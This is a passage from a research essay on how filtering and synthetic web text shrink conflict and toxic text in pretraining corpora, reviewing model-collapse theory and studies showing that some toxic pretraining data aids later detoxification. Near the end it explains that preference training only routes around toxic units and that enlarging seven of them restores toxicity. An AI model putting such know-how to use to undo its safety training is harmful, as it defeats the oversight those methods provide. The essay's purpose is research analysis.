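Differences of that size are common in curation. C4's word list made pages in African American English about 0.62 times as likely to survive as pages in white-aligned English. Removing toxic posts would make a post from the communities that argue about AI 0.73 times as likely to survive as one from the general communities. For comments of every kind, Graf and colleagues' results imply a figure of about 0.54 before any quality classifier runs. (This is the 71.9% that survived extraction multiplied by the ratio of 11.6% to 15.4%, assuming that extraction rarely loses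 a page's main text.) None of these numbers measures conflict text directly, and most comments aren't quarrels. But the numbers make it likely that filtering reduces the share of incivility by at least as much as contamination does. The case is weaker for polite disagreement, because much of it appears in essays, reviews and news reports that pass every filter.

The effect of filtering wouldn't be difficult to measure directly. A developer could label samples from one crawl for disagreement, incivility and adversarial text, then repeat the count after each filter. Running an AI-text detector on the same samples would show how much of any remaining decline came from synthetic pages.

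C4's word list was removing human quarrels years before ChatGPT, so developers already knew how to build assistants from heavily filtered text. Even a small share of a modern corpus can be a large amount of text. If only 1% of the general English text that Reflection kept were conflict text, Beam's developers would have had 67 billion tokens of it, more than two-fifths the size of C4.

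## What repeated training on model output does to rare views

A corpus that loses some of its conflict text once may still contain plenty. Repeated losses would be more serious. A model trained on slightly milder text might write even milder text, which the next crawl would collect. After enough rounds, a rare view could vanish.

Three mechanisms could make a rare view rarer. Dilution lowers its share of the text as other text is added. Sampling loss removes it by chance when a finite collection of text happens not to include it. Biased copying gradually reduces it because models reproduce it less often than it appeared in their training data. Researchers often discuss all three as model collapse, but their effects differ greatly at the scale of the web.

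### Dilution and sampling loss

Suppose that 5% of human text is conflict text, that 1% of synthetic text is, and that 35% of a corpus is synthetic. The share of conflict text in the whole corpus is then

0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 1% = 3.6%.

The 5% and 1% are illustrations, while the 35% matches the estimates for new web pages. The share stays at 3.6% as long as these three inputs stay the same, so dilution doesn't get worse by itself.

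A smaller sample is more likely to miss a rare view. If a view appears in one of every 1,000 documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents will miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Suppose a model trains on such a sample, and each later model trains only on 1,000 documents written by the one before. Even if every model reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly, a view missing from one sample cannot appear in any later one. The chance that the view has disappeared is about 73% by the fifth sample and 84% by the tenth.

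*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the best-known paper on the subject, proved that this process always ends with a single surviving item. An item's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so the view in this example would take over one time in 1,000 and vanish the other 999. The process isn't biased toward the majority, but it takes less bad luck to eliminate a rare view.

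A larger sample almost removes the danger. With 10,000 documents, the chance of missing the view in one round is about one in 22,000. In the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers had left after removing duplicates, a view this common would appear about 9.7 million times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculated how long chance alone would take to reduce a corpus to one item. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed the loss. Chance could remove a view found in only a handful of documents much sooner, but it doesn't threaten disagreement or rudeness in general.

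### Biased copying

Suppose instead that each model reproduces conflict text at *k* times the rate in its training data. If the first model trains on human text with a rate of *h*, and each later model trains only on its predecessor's output, the rate after *t* rounds is *h* × *k*ᵗ. If *h* is 5% and *k* is 0.2, conflict text falls to 1% after one round, 0.2% after two, and 0.04% after three.

A steady supply of human text changes this completely. Let *a* be the synthetic share of each corpus and *xₜ* the rate of conflict text in the corpus for round *t*. The human part contributes (1 − *a*)*h*. A model trained on the previous corpus wrote the synthetic part, which therefore contributes *a* × *k* × *xₜ₋₁*. Together,

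*xₜ* = (1 − *a*)*h* + *akxₜ₋₁*.

The rate stops falling when *xₜ* equals *xₜ₋₁*. Solving for that value gives

*x* = (1 − *a*)*h* / (1 − *ak*).

With *a* at 35%, the rate settles at 3.25% / 0.93, or about 3.5%. Nearly all of the fall happens in the first round, which repeats the dilution example. All later rounds combined lower the rate by only another tenth of a percentage point.

In a third case, developers keep all the old text but add only synthetic text, in batches as large as the original corpus. The table compares the three cases.

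| Rounds of model output | Synthetic text replaces everything | Synthetic text accumulates, no new human text | Every corpus is 65% human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 9 | Almost 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |

When text accumulates, the share of conflict text keeps falling, but more and more slowly. The amount never falls, because nobody deletes anything. After nine rounds, the corpus is ten times its original size and contains about 1.7 times as much conflict text as at the start.

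These calculations assume that people keep arguing at the same rate, that curation treats human and synthetic text alike, and that *k* is the same for every model. A *k* of 0.2 is probably too low for incivility. In the GPT-5.2 experiment on Reddit threads, average toxicity was between a quarter and a third of the human average, although an average score isn't a share of hostile comments. For disagreement, *k* could be close to 1, in which case copying would remove nothing. Models that imitate hostile people can exceed the human rate.

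Part of the bias comes from temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable words. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the frequencies it learned. At a temperature *T*, the odds of each option are raised to the power 1/*T*, so at 0.7 a 5% minority falls to about 1.5% of the output. If the next model trained only on that output and wrote at the same temperature, the minority would fall to 0.25%, then to 0.02%. The minority loses a larger share of what remains each time, which a constant *k* leaves out. (This is a simplification, because real models choose one token at a time.) *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves more generally that at low temperatures, one output eventually dominates the dataset from almost any starting point.

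On the web, post-training is probably a larger source of bias than temperature. If developers train every assistant to be equally polite, an assistant's rudeness may depend very little on how much rudeness its pretraining data contained. Synthetic text would then have a roughly constant rate of incivility, such as 1%, and the overall share would stay at 3.6% instead of falling further with each round of training.

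### The original experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested repeated training with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation of the model on this output, and each later generation on the output of the one before it.

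The researchers tested each generation on real Wikipedia text using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When later generations received none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. OPT-125m had scored 115 before it saw any Wikipedia training text, so the later generations retained much of what the first had learned. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text every round, the damage was minor.

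A growing share of the output was text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, as one would expect if rare material was disappearing. But later models also produced strange passages that the original model would almost never have generated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Penalizing repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

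This design combined sampling loss with biased copying. The models generated text with beam search, which searches for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search can leave out an unusual phrase even when the model has learned exactly how often people use it.

### Keeping the old text

In most early experiments, researchers discarded the old training text after each round, which no developer does. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares discarding the old text with keeping it. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which the researchers either used in place of the previous training text or added to it.

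Error on test stories rose from round to round for every model size when new synthetic text replaced the old text, but stayed level or fell when the new text was added to the old. The larger quantity of text didn't explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when a growing amount of purely synthetic text replaced the old text. Generating the text at a low temperature sped up the decline under replacement. TinyStories was itself written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data in this experiment was already synthetic and contained little of the variety found in human writing.

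The team also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that predicts an output from a weighted sum of inputs. Each model generates outputs with random noise, and the next model fits them. If *E* is the first model's error, then after *n* rounds the error is

- *nE* with replacement, and
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)*E* with accumulation.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by 1.55. With accumulation, the text from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the fitted model only 1/*i* as much as it would with replacement. The error is measured in squares, so that round's contribution shrinks to 1/*i*².

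A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare views survive. If a view appears in one of every 1,000 documents, a model could lose it with almost no change in its average score. In an example from the same paper, models that generate images of faces were trained on accumulated data, and their output kept major differences such as gender but seemed to lose smaller details such as glasses. Their error also rose slowly, unlike the language models' error.

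### An error that more data cannot remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion about mixtures of real and synthetic data. They also studied linear regression, but they held the synthetic share fixed and let the total amount of data grow. In the simplest case, the error is approximately

*σ*²*d*/*n* + *a*²*c*²,

where *σ*² is the amount of random noise, *d* the number of inputs, *n* the number of examples, *a* the synthetic share, and *c*² the size of the mismatch between the synthetic and real data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The fitted model ends up at a weighted average of the true relationship and the false one in the synthetic data, which leaves it a fraction *a* of the way towards the false one. Squaring that distance gives *a*²*c*².

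The paper warns that a synthetic share of just 1% can cause collapse, meaning that larger training sets eventually stop reducing error. But the permanent error at a 1% share is only one ten-thousandth of *c*², compared with about an eighth of *c*² at 35%. If *σ*² and *c*² are equal, the permanent error becomes as large as the ordinary error at 10,000 examples per input with 1% synthetic data, and at about eight examples with 35%.

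The two regression results are compatible because they assume different flaws in synthetic data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof, each round adds new random errors that mostly cancel out, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues assume a consistent mismatch that remains. Chatbot politeness is consistent across models, so it is more like the mismatch than the random errors. For conflict text, the closest equivalent of the permanent error is the gap between the human rate of 5% and the 3.5% at which the copying calculation settles.

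Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and synthetic imitations of them. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but it did not stop within the experiment. In a further test with only synthetic text, deeper models did better than shallower ones on smaller training sets and worse on the largest.

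### What counts as collapse

Much of the dispute comes from researchers using "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the accumulation study, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some definitions count any increase in average error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit. Still others are about whether rare data disappears or whether models produce text unlike anything in the original data.

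In one experiment on generated faces, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the models had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same figure as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar split in later work, with some researchers arguing that accumulation only delays the problem. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic text can still end up worse than one trained purely on real data.

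The definition of model collapse that matters for rare views is the disappearance of rare data, and Schaeffer and colleagues are much less reassuring about this than their title suggests. They expect that average error won't explode under realistic conditions but that "real tail data and modes will be lost", though how much and how fast is unclear. (Tail data is the rare part of a distribution, and a mode is one of its common types.) They also knew of no work connecting this loss to whether old data accumulates. The main evidence against catastrophic collapse therefore doesn't settle whether unusual opinions survive.

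### How much human text is enough

In May 2026, Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that a single human-made data point could prevent collapse. The story is based on *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes models of coin flips and counts of random events. Each model generates data, and researchers fit the next model by choosing the settings that make that data most probable. With no outside data, this process ends in collapse. In several of these models, adding one outside data point in each round prevents collapse, however much synthetic data there is.

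The outside point prevents collapse only if one arrives every round, and preventing collapse means only that the process doesn't get permanently stuck. Jangjoo and colleagues' formula for the process's long-run behavior can be applied to a view that appears in 5% of human texts. With one random human text per round, the view's share would still average 5% over time, but it would be below 0.1% more than half the time, with occasional spells when the view was common. With 100 human texts per round, the share would usually stay between about 2% and 8%.

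A few human texts can preserve a rare view here only because the models copy without bias. Each new human text can restore a view that chance has removed, and no bias then reduces its share again. If models copied the view at a fifth of its rate, and one text in a million was human, the view's long-run share would be about one in 16 million under the formula for biased copying. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks operate under very different conditions from the models they analysed.

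### Training methods that protect rare text

Developers could also change how models learn from a mixture of human and synthetic text. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, truncated cross-entropy, which was published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* and covered in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026). Normally, a model's penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. Truncated cross-entropy sets the penalty to zero whenever *p* is above a threshold such as 0.9, so the model learns nothing more from tokens it already predicts confidently. Models tend to be especially confident about text they wrote, so the rule reduces the influence of synthetic text without developers having to identify it.

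The researchers tested this over six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier text, and the researchers added one new batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. With truncated cross-entropy, models tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance failed. The tests covered facts, reasoning, mathematics and grammar.

None of these tests measured whether dissenting views survived. The method might help preserve an inventive insult, because it contains words that are hard to predict, but it might ignore most of a minority opinion expressed entirely in ordinary phrases.

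Another approach is to check synthetic text before using it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites research in which verifying or correcting synthetic data prevented collapse, and other research in which selection sped it up because the selected data were biased. A quality filter that selects for calm explanations could likewise speed up the loss of conflict text.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, propose using detectors to deal with synthetic text. If a detector removed 70% of the synthetic pages and 1% of the human ones from a corpus that was 35% synthetic, the synthetic share would fall to 14%. The long-run rate of conflict text in the earlier example would then rise from 3.5% to 4.4%. The gain would be smaller for short comments, which detectors often misclassify.

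### Drift in opinions and stereotypes

Experiments that track social content across generations of models address the worry about lost disagreement more directly than tests of average error do. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* describes one of the broadest sets of such experiments, which used tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each of 20 generations, the team trained a new small base model on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added a mix of that model's output and new human text to the pool.

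With a collection of ordinary tweets, almost nothing changed when one-sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. Losses of quality and variety grew as that share rose to an eighth and then a quarter, and levelled off at about a half. One set of Reddit posts lost a good deal of both quality and variety, while tweets by senators lost little of either. Across 1,600 further runs on smaller groups of texts, the groups with more negative human posts lost slightly more quality, but negativity had no clear overall effect on variety.

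The team also found that repeated training could strengthen, weaken or reverse a model's initial political bias, depending on the political leaning of the human texts. This counts against the assumption that repeated training always pushes opinion in one direction.

When models were trained on several kinds of text at once, the human text from one platform had little influence on what they wrote for another. If this holds in large models, adding many synthetic product pages might hardly change how a model continues a political argument on a forum. Synthetic text is most common on commercial and obscure sites, so its share of a whole crawl could overstate its effect on text containing disagreement and hostility.

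Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender stereotypes instead. They trained a small model on 27,752 short professional biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it had written. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography. In the other, it wrote new biographies after seeing three human examples. They measured how unequally the model recognized the professions of men and women, and gave it a general knowledge test.

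| Round | Gender gap, continued biographies | Knowledge score | Gender gap, new biographies | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

In both versions, the gap widened after one round, while the knowledge score barely moved. Perplexity on each round's training text kept improving, since a model's own writing is easy to predict. A developer who watched only these general measures could have missed the change. In the version with new biographies, the gap later returned almost to its starting point, but by then the model was doing little better than guessing on the knowledge test. Proskurina and colleagues used a single small model and very little text, and they studied stereotypes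 rather than conflict text. Their results still suggest that social content can shift before a model shows obvious damage.

### How real training differs

Laboratory experiments that repeatedly train models on model output exaggerate some dangers of training on the web and leave out others. Their small corpora make rare views more likely to disappear by chance. A view that appears in one of every 1,000 texts has about a 2% chance of being absent from a sample of 4,000, but that chance is negligible in billions of documents. The most extreme experiments also discard or overwrite human text, while developers can return to web crawls from before ChatGPT. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI laboratories have already collected that text.

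Most loops also involve one model or a few small ones, whereas many different models write the web's synthetic text. That variety may help, as the title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) claims. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in theory, a model's stability depends on whether a chain of training data links it to an unstable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can therefore remain stable if the model that wrote the text has stable sources. But variety among models protects conflict text only if some of them write it.

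The loops described here mostly used base models or models that hadn't been trained to be polite assistants, so they provide little evidence about how much conflict disappears when a post-trained assistant writes a page. They also left out the people who choose which output to publish. Someone may ask for ten versions of a post and publish the angriest because it will attract attention, or a company may reject anything that could offend a customer. The web contains both kinds of publisher, and either choice would change *k*.

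The loops also kept human text fixed. In the copying formula, the long-run rate of conflict text is proportional to *h*, the human rate. If people began to write half as much conflict text, the long-run rate would fall from 3.5% to about 1.7%, a larger drop than 35% synthetic text causes in the same example.

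## What toxic pretraining text does for later alignment

With a steady supply of human text, contamination would lower the share of conflict text without eliminating it. Whether that matters for alignment depends on what a model learns from such text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that small base models were less toxic when they had been trained on less abuse. After post-training, however, models that had been trained on a moderate amount of abuse were less toxic than those trained on almost none. This is the strongest evidence that alignment can suffer when pretraining data contains too little hostility, although it concerns only incivility.

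### Why a rarely seen concept is hard to suppress

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Steering changes a model's behavior by shifting its activations along such a direction while it generates text, for example away from toxicity.

A model has to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in its activation vector, so the directions representing them overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it means that steering a model away from one concept can also affect others. Suppose the directions for toxicity and human anatomy have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units away from anatomy, and the model may get worse at writing about the body. With a cosine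 similarity of 0.1, the activations would move only 1 unit away from anatomy.

Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other concept:

*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|, for all *j* other than *i*,

where each *v* is an arrow of length 1. They use the absolute value because opposite directions are as hard to change separately as identical ones.

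Geometry limits how low entanglement can go. If a model has *N* directions in *M* dimensions, and *N* is larger than *M*, the most entangled concept must score at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*)).

For three directions in a flat plane, this minimum is 0.5, reached when the lines through them are 60 degrees apart. One concept can score lower only if others score higher. If two of the lines are 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third concept scores 0.17 and the other two score 0.94. The researchers suspected that rare concepts tend to end up in crowded positions like those of the first two.

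They tested this with a tiny artificial language that had three repeating patterns. Each pattern ran through the same four symbols in a different order, producing four distinct sequences. The model therefore had 12 features to represent in 4 dimensions, which put the theoretical minimum entanglement at √(8 / (11 × 4)), or 0.43. They made one pattern rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The common sequences had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the minimum. The rare sequences had even higher entanglement, but it dropped sharply towards the average of the others as their share of the training data grew.

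Real models are much less crowded than this one. The minimum never exceeds 1/√*M*, which is about 0.03 for the main experiment's 1,024-dimensional models, so the formula doesn't force much entanglement in them. Training might still entangle toxicity with other features if the data contains too few examples of abuse for the model to learn what distinguishes it.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

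For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with the design of Olmo-1B, an earlier and much smaller relative of Olmo 3. The clean text came from C4, the corpus that excludes every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. The toxic text came from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random starting points.

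Every model trained on the same amount of clean text, so a shortage of it can't explain any differences between them. The models with more 4chan text trained on more text in total, but this made little difference to their general ability. At the same number of training tokens, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%, ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%. The average on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%.

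The models became steadily better at recognizing toxicity as the share of 4chan text rose. The researchers tested this with Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and people with disabilities. They asked each model whether a statement was toxic and compared its answers with human labels.

The researchers also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the model represents the concept in a form that is easy to use. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The probes' average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18).

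The improvement was small, but it was larger among the most accurate heads, which are the ones steering uses. The confidence interval seems to describe variation among heads rather than among training runs, so another pair of models might differ by more or less. The comparison also left out the models trained with 10% 4chan text, which did best under steering.

The researchers then listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the other. But the clean model's list also included "Gay", and the other model's included "Jews". Both models may have learned to treat the mention of a minority as a sign of abuse, the same error Hede and colleagues found in Perspective API.

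None of these tests measured entanglement in Olmo-1B. The probes would become more accurate if toxicity became less entangled with other concepts, but also if the model represented toxicity more strongly.

### What steering achieved

Li and colleagues steered each model by shifting the 30 heads whose probes were most accurate, at three strengths. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The latter are unfinished texts that were chosen because GPT-2, an older model, tends to continue them with toxic text. Perspective API scored the output from 0 to 100.

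The researchers also measured how much each method reduced general language ability. They recorded the loss (the average −ln *p* penalty per token) on ordinary web text, where lower is better. The table shows results on Toxigen.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text | Loss, no 4chan text | Loss, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
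| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected. Weak steering made that model less toxic than the clean one, cutting its toxicity by two-thirds and the clean model's by only an eighth. Steering also made both models slightly worse at predicting text. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, rose from 13.7 to 14.2 in the model trained on 4chan text and from 13.5 to 13.9 in the clean model.

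Stronger steering fits the theory less well. At the highest strength, the loss rose by 0.61 in the model trained on 4chan text and by 0.28 in the clean one. If training on 4chan text had made toxicity less entangled, steering at the same strength should have done less damage to that model's other abilities. But the same setting may have changed one model more than the other, so it's fairer to compare results at a similar loss.

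On Toxigen, the model trained on 4chan text did much better than the clean model. It reached a toxicity of 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model got no lower than 19.8, at a loss of 2.88. Its advantage was much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. With weak steering, it reached a toxicity of 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needed medium steering to reach 20.4, at a loss of 2.72. With more steering, the two were about level, with the 4chan model at 14.3 (loss 2.85) and the clean model at 13.3 (loss 2.88). The steering directions seem to come from probes trained on Toxigen statements, which would make RealToxicityPrompts the more independent test.

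A 4chan share of about 10% worked best. Above that, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues describe 25% as deliberately exaggerated and advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

### What ordinary post-training achieved

Developers usually align assistants through further training, so it matters more whether toxic pretraining text also helps with that training. Li and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, and direct preference optimization, which trains it on preferences between responses. For both methods, they used general-purpose data sets rather than ones designed to remove toxicity.

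| Share of 4chan text | Toxigen, supervised fine-tuning | Toxigen, preference training | RealToxicityPrompts, preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text was less than two points better on Toxigen than the clean model. Fine-tuning reduced its toxicity by 12 points, compared with 2 for the clean model, but most of the extra reduction only offset its higher toxicity before fine-tuning. A benefit this small could be due to chance, because there were only two training runs per mixture and these figures have no published margin of error.

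The benefit after preference training was much larger, at 11 points on Toxigen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, and it followed a consistent pattern across the different shares of 4chan text. General language ability was almost unaffected, as the loss was 2.73 with 10% 4chan text and 2.71 with none. One plausible explanation is that preference training contrasts better and worse answers, whereas example responses contain only good behavior. A model that can already distinguish an insult from a blunt remark may more easily learn why raters preferred one answer to another. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

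They also found that, under strong steering, the model trained on 4chan text resisted attack prompts somewhat better than the clean model did.

### Preference training bypasses toxicity

Li and colleagues took their idea partly from research on what preference training changes inside a model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied these changes in GPT-2 medium, a small, older model. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments, then used it to find the parts of the model that produce toxic words.

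Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 units that work roughly like switches. A unit has a key *k*, which determines what it responds to, and a value *v*, which it adds to the activations when it responds. If *x* stands for the current activations, the unit adds

*f*(*x* · *k*) × *v*,

where *f* is close to zero unless *x* matches the key well. The team found units whose values made swear words more likely, and others that favored words such as "stupid" or "hypocritical". Subtracting the probe's direction from the final layer's activations cut average toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.245, on a scale from 0 to 1.

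The researchers then applied direct preference optimization, using pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Let *P* be the new probability of the ordinary continuation divided by its original probability, and *Q* the same ratio for the toxic one. For each pair, the method tries to reduce

−ln *σ*(*β* × ln(*P*/*Q*)),

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) and *β* is a constant. Before training, *P* and *Q* are both 1 and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the ordinary continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the penalty falls to 0.22 when *β* is 1. The model can achieve this without losing its ability to write toxic text. It only has to use that ability less often.

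Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed, including the keys and values of the toxic units. Many tiny weight changes across the layers had shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the toxic keys. When the researchers made the keys of just seven toxic units ten times larger, toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level.

If post-training works by steering a model around toxicity, the model may need to represent toxicity well enough to avoid it. This supports Li and colleagues' argument, but a model that has learned abuse from 4chan probably also keeps the ability to produce it, and someone with access to the weights might restore that behavior. Li and colleagues didn't test whether their models returned to toxic behavior more readily after further training.

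### Earlier evidence from toxicity filters

Two years earlier, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) had found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering toxic text out of training data makes models worse at recognizing toxicity. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two public corpora, one of which was C4 without its word-list filter. For some versions, they removed documents that Perspective API scored above a chosen toxicity threshold.

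Filtering more of the toxic text out of the pretraining data made the model's output less toxic, but it also made the model worse at identifying toxicity and answering general questions. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data and lowered scores by an average of 2.7%.

Losing so much data could explain some of that decline, but the team also tried a reverse filter that removed the least toxic 8%. Despite having less data, models trained on the remaining text scored 1.7% higher on general questions than models trained on everything, and they were the best of all at identifying toxicity on every test set.

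Before each identification test, the researchers trained the models further on labeled examples of toxic and harmless text, but this did not fully make up for what the models had missed in pretraining. But the shortfalls were often small. When the researchers removed one collection of web pages that made up 7% of the other corpus, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 86.4% on a difficult hate-speech test and from 90.8% to 90.3% on Toxigen.

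Books were the most toxic source in that corpus and among the best written. Removing them reduced both toxic output and the ability to recognize toxicity. Removing the social sources, which made up only 1.2% of the data, had almost no effect on either. If this holds for newer models, they may learn a good deal about hostility from novels and ordinary web pages, and losing some forum arguments from the training data may do little harm.

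### Evidence from larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with larger models. The closest test is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which used models that were not much larger, at 1.7 billion parameters, but trained them on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests. The other models were also trained on text about harmful subjects, and probes separated safe from unsafe text more accurately in models that were given this material earlier in training.

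Sam and colleagues say that their results complement Li and colleagues' findings. But Sam and colleagues trained their models on rewritten harmful pages instead of raw abuse. Another model had added warnings, examples of refusals and, in some versions, tags marking unsafe text. This guidance may have helped more than the exposure to harm.

*Alignment Pretraining* offers similar indirect support from experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Removing discussion of misbehaving AI systems improved alignment less than adding documents about well-behaved ones. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The paper compares this to the 4chan result, because in both cases models seemed to benefit from training on text about the behavior they should avoid. But the added documents were synthetic and described how AI systems behave, not rudeness.

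Filtering works well for some kinds of harmful text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models lacked this knowledge and learned it slowly even when the researchers trained them on such text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that harmful pretraining text helps later alignment control propensities, such as rudeness, but not precise knowledge. A model can be rude without knowing any particular fact, so filtering doesn't reliably prevent rudeness. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct it. The researchers present this as speculation. If they are right, only some adversarial text may be worth keeping. Reading about manipulation might help a model resist it, while a detailed guide to running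 a scam could be knowledge that developers would do better to remove.

An experiment with medical text suggests that a model doesn't always need to have read about a subject to avoid it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed medical words and phrases from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and didn't refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often.

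The paper's explanation is that the model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because most words in insults also appear in harmless text. The filtered models also struggled with finer distinctions, such as whether a passage was about neurology or infectious disease. Telling teasing from abuse is probably closer to that task than to spotting a medical question.

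Another way to make models less toxic is to limit what they learn from toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that identifies the tokens most responsible for toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reduced toxicity to as little as a tenth of the level in untreated models and a third of the level in models treated with methods such as direct preference optimization. Developers can therefore make a model's output much less toxic without adding abuse to its training data.

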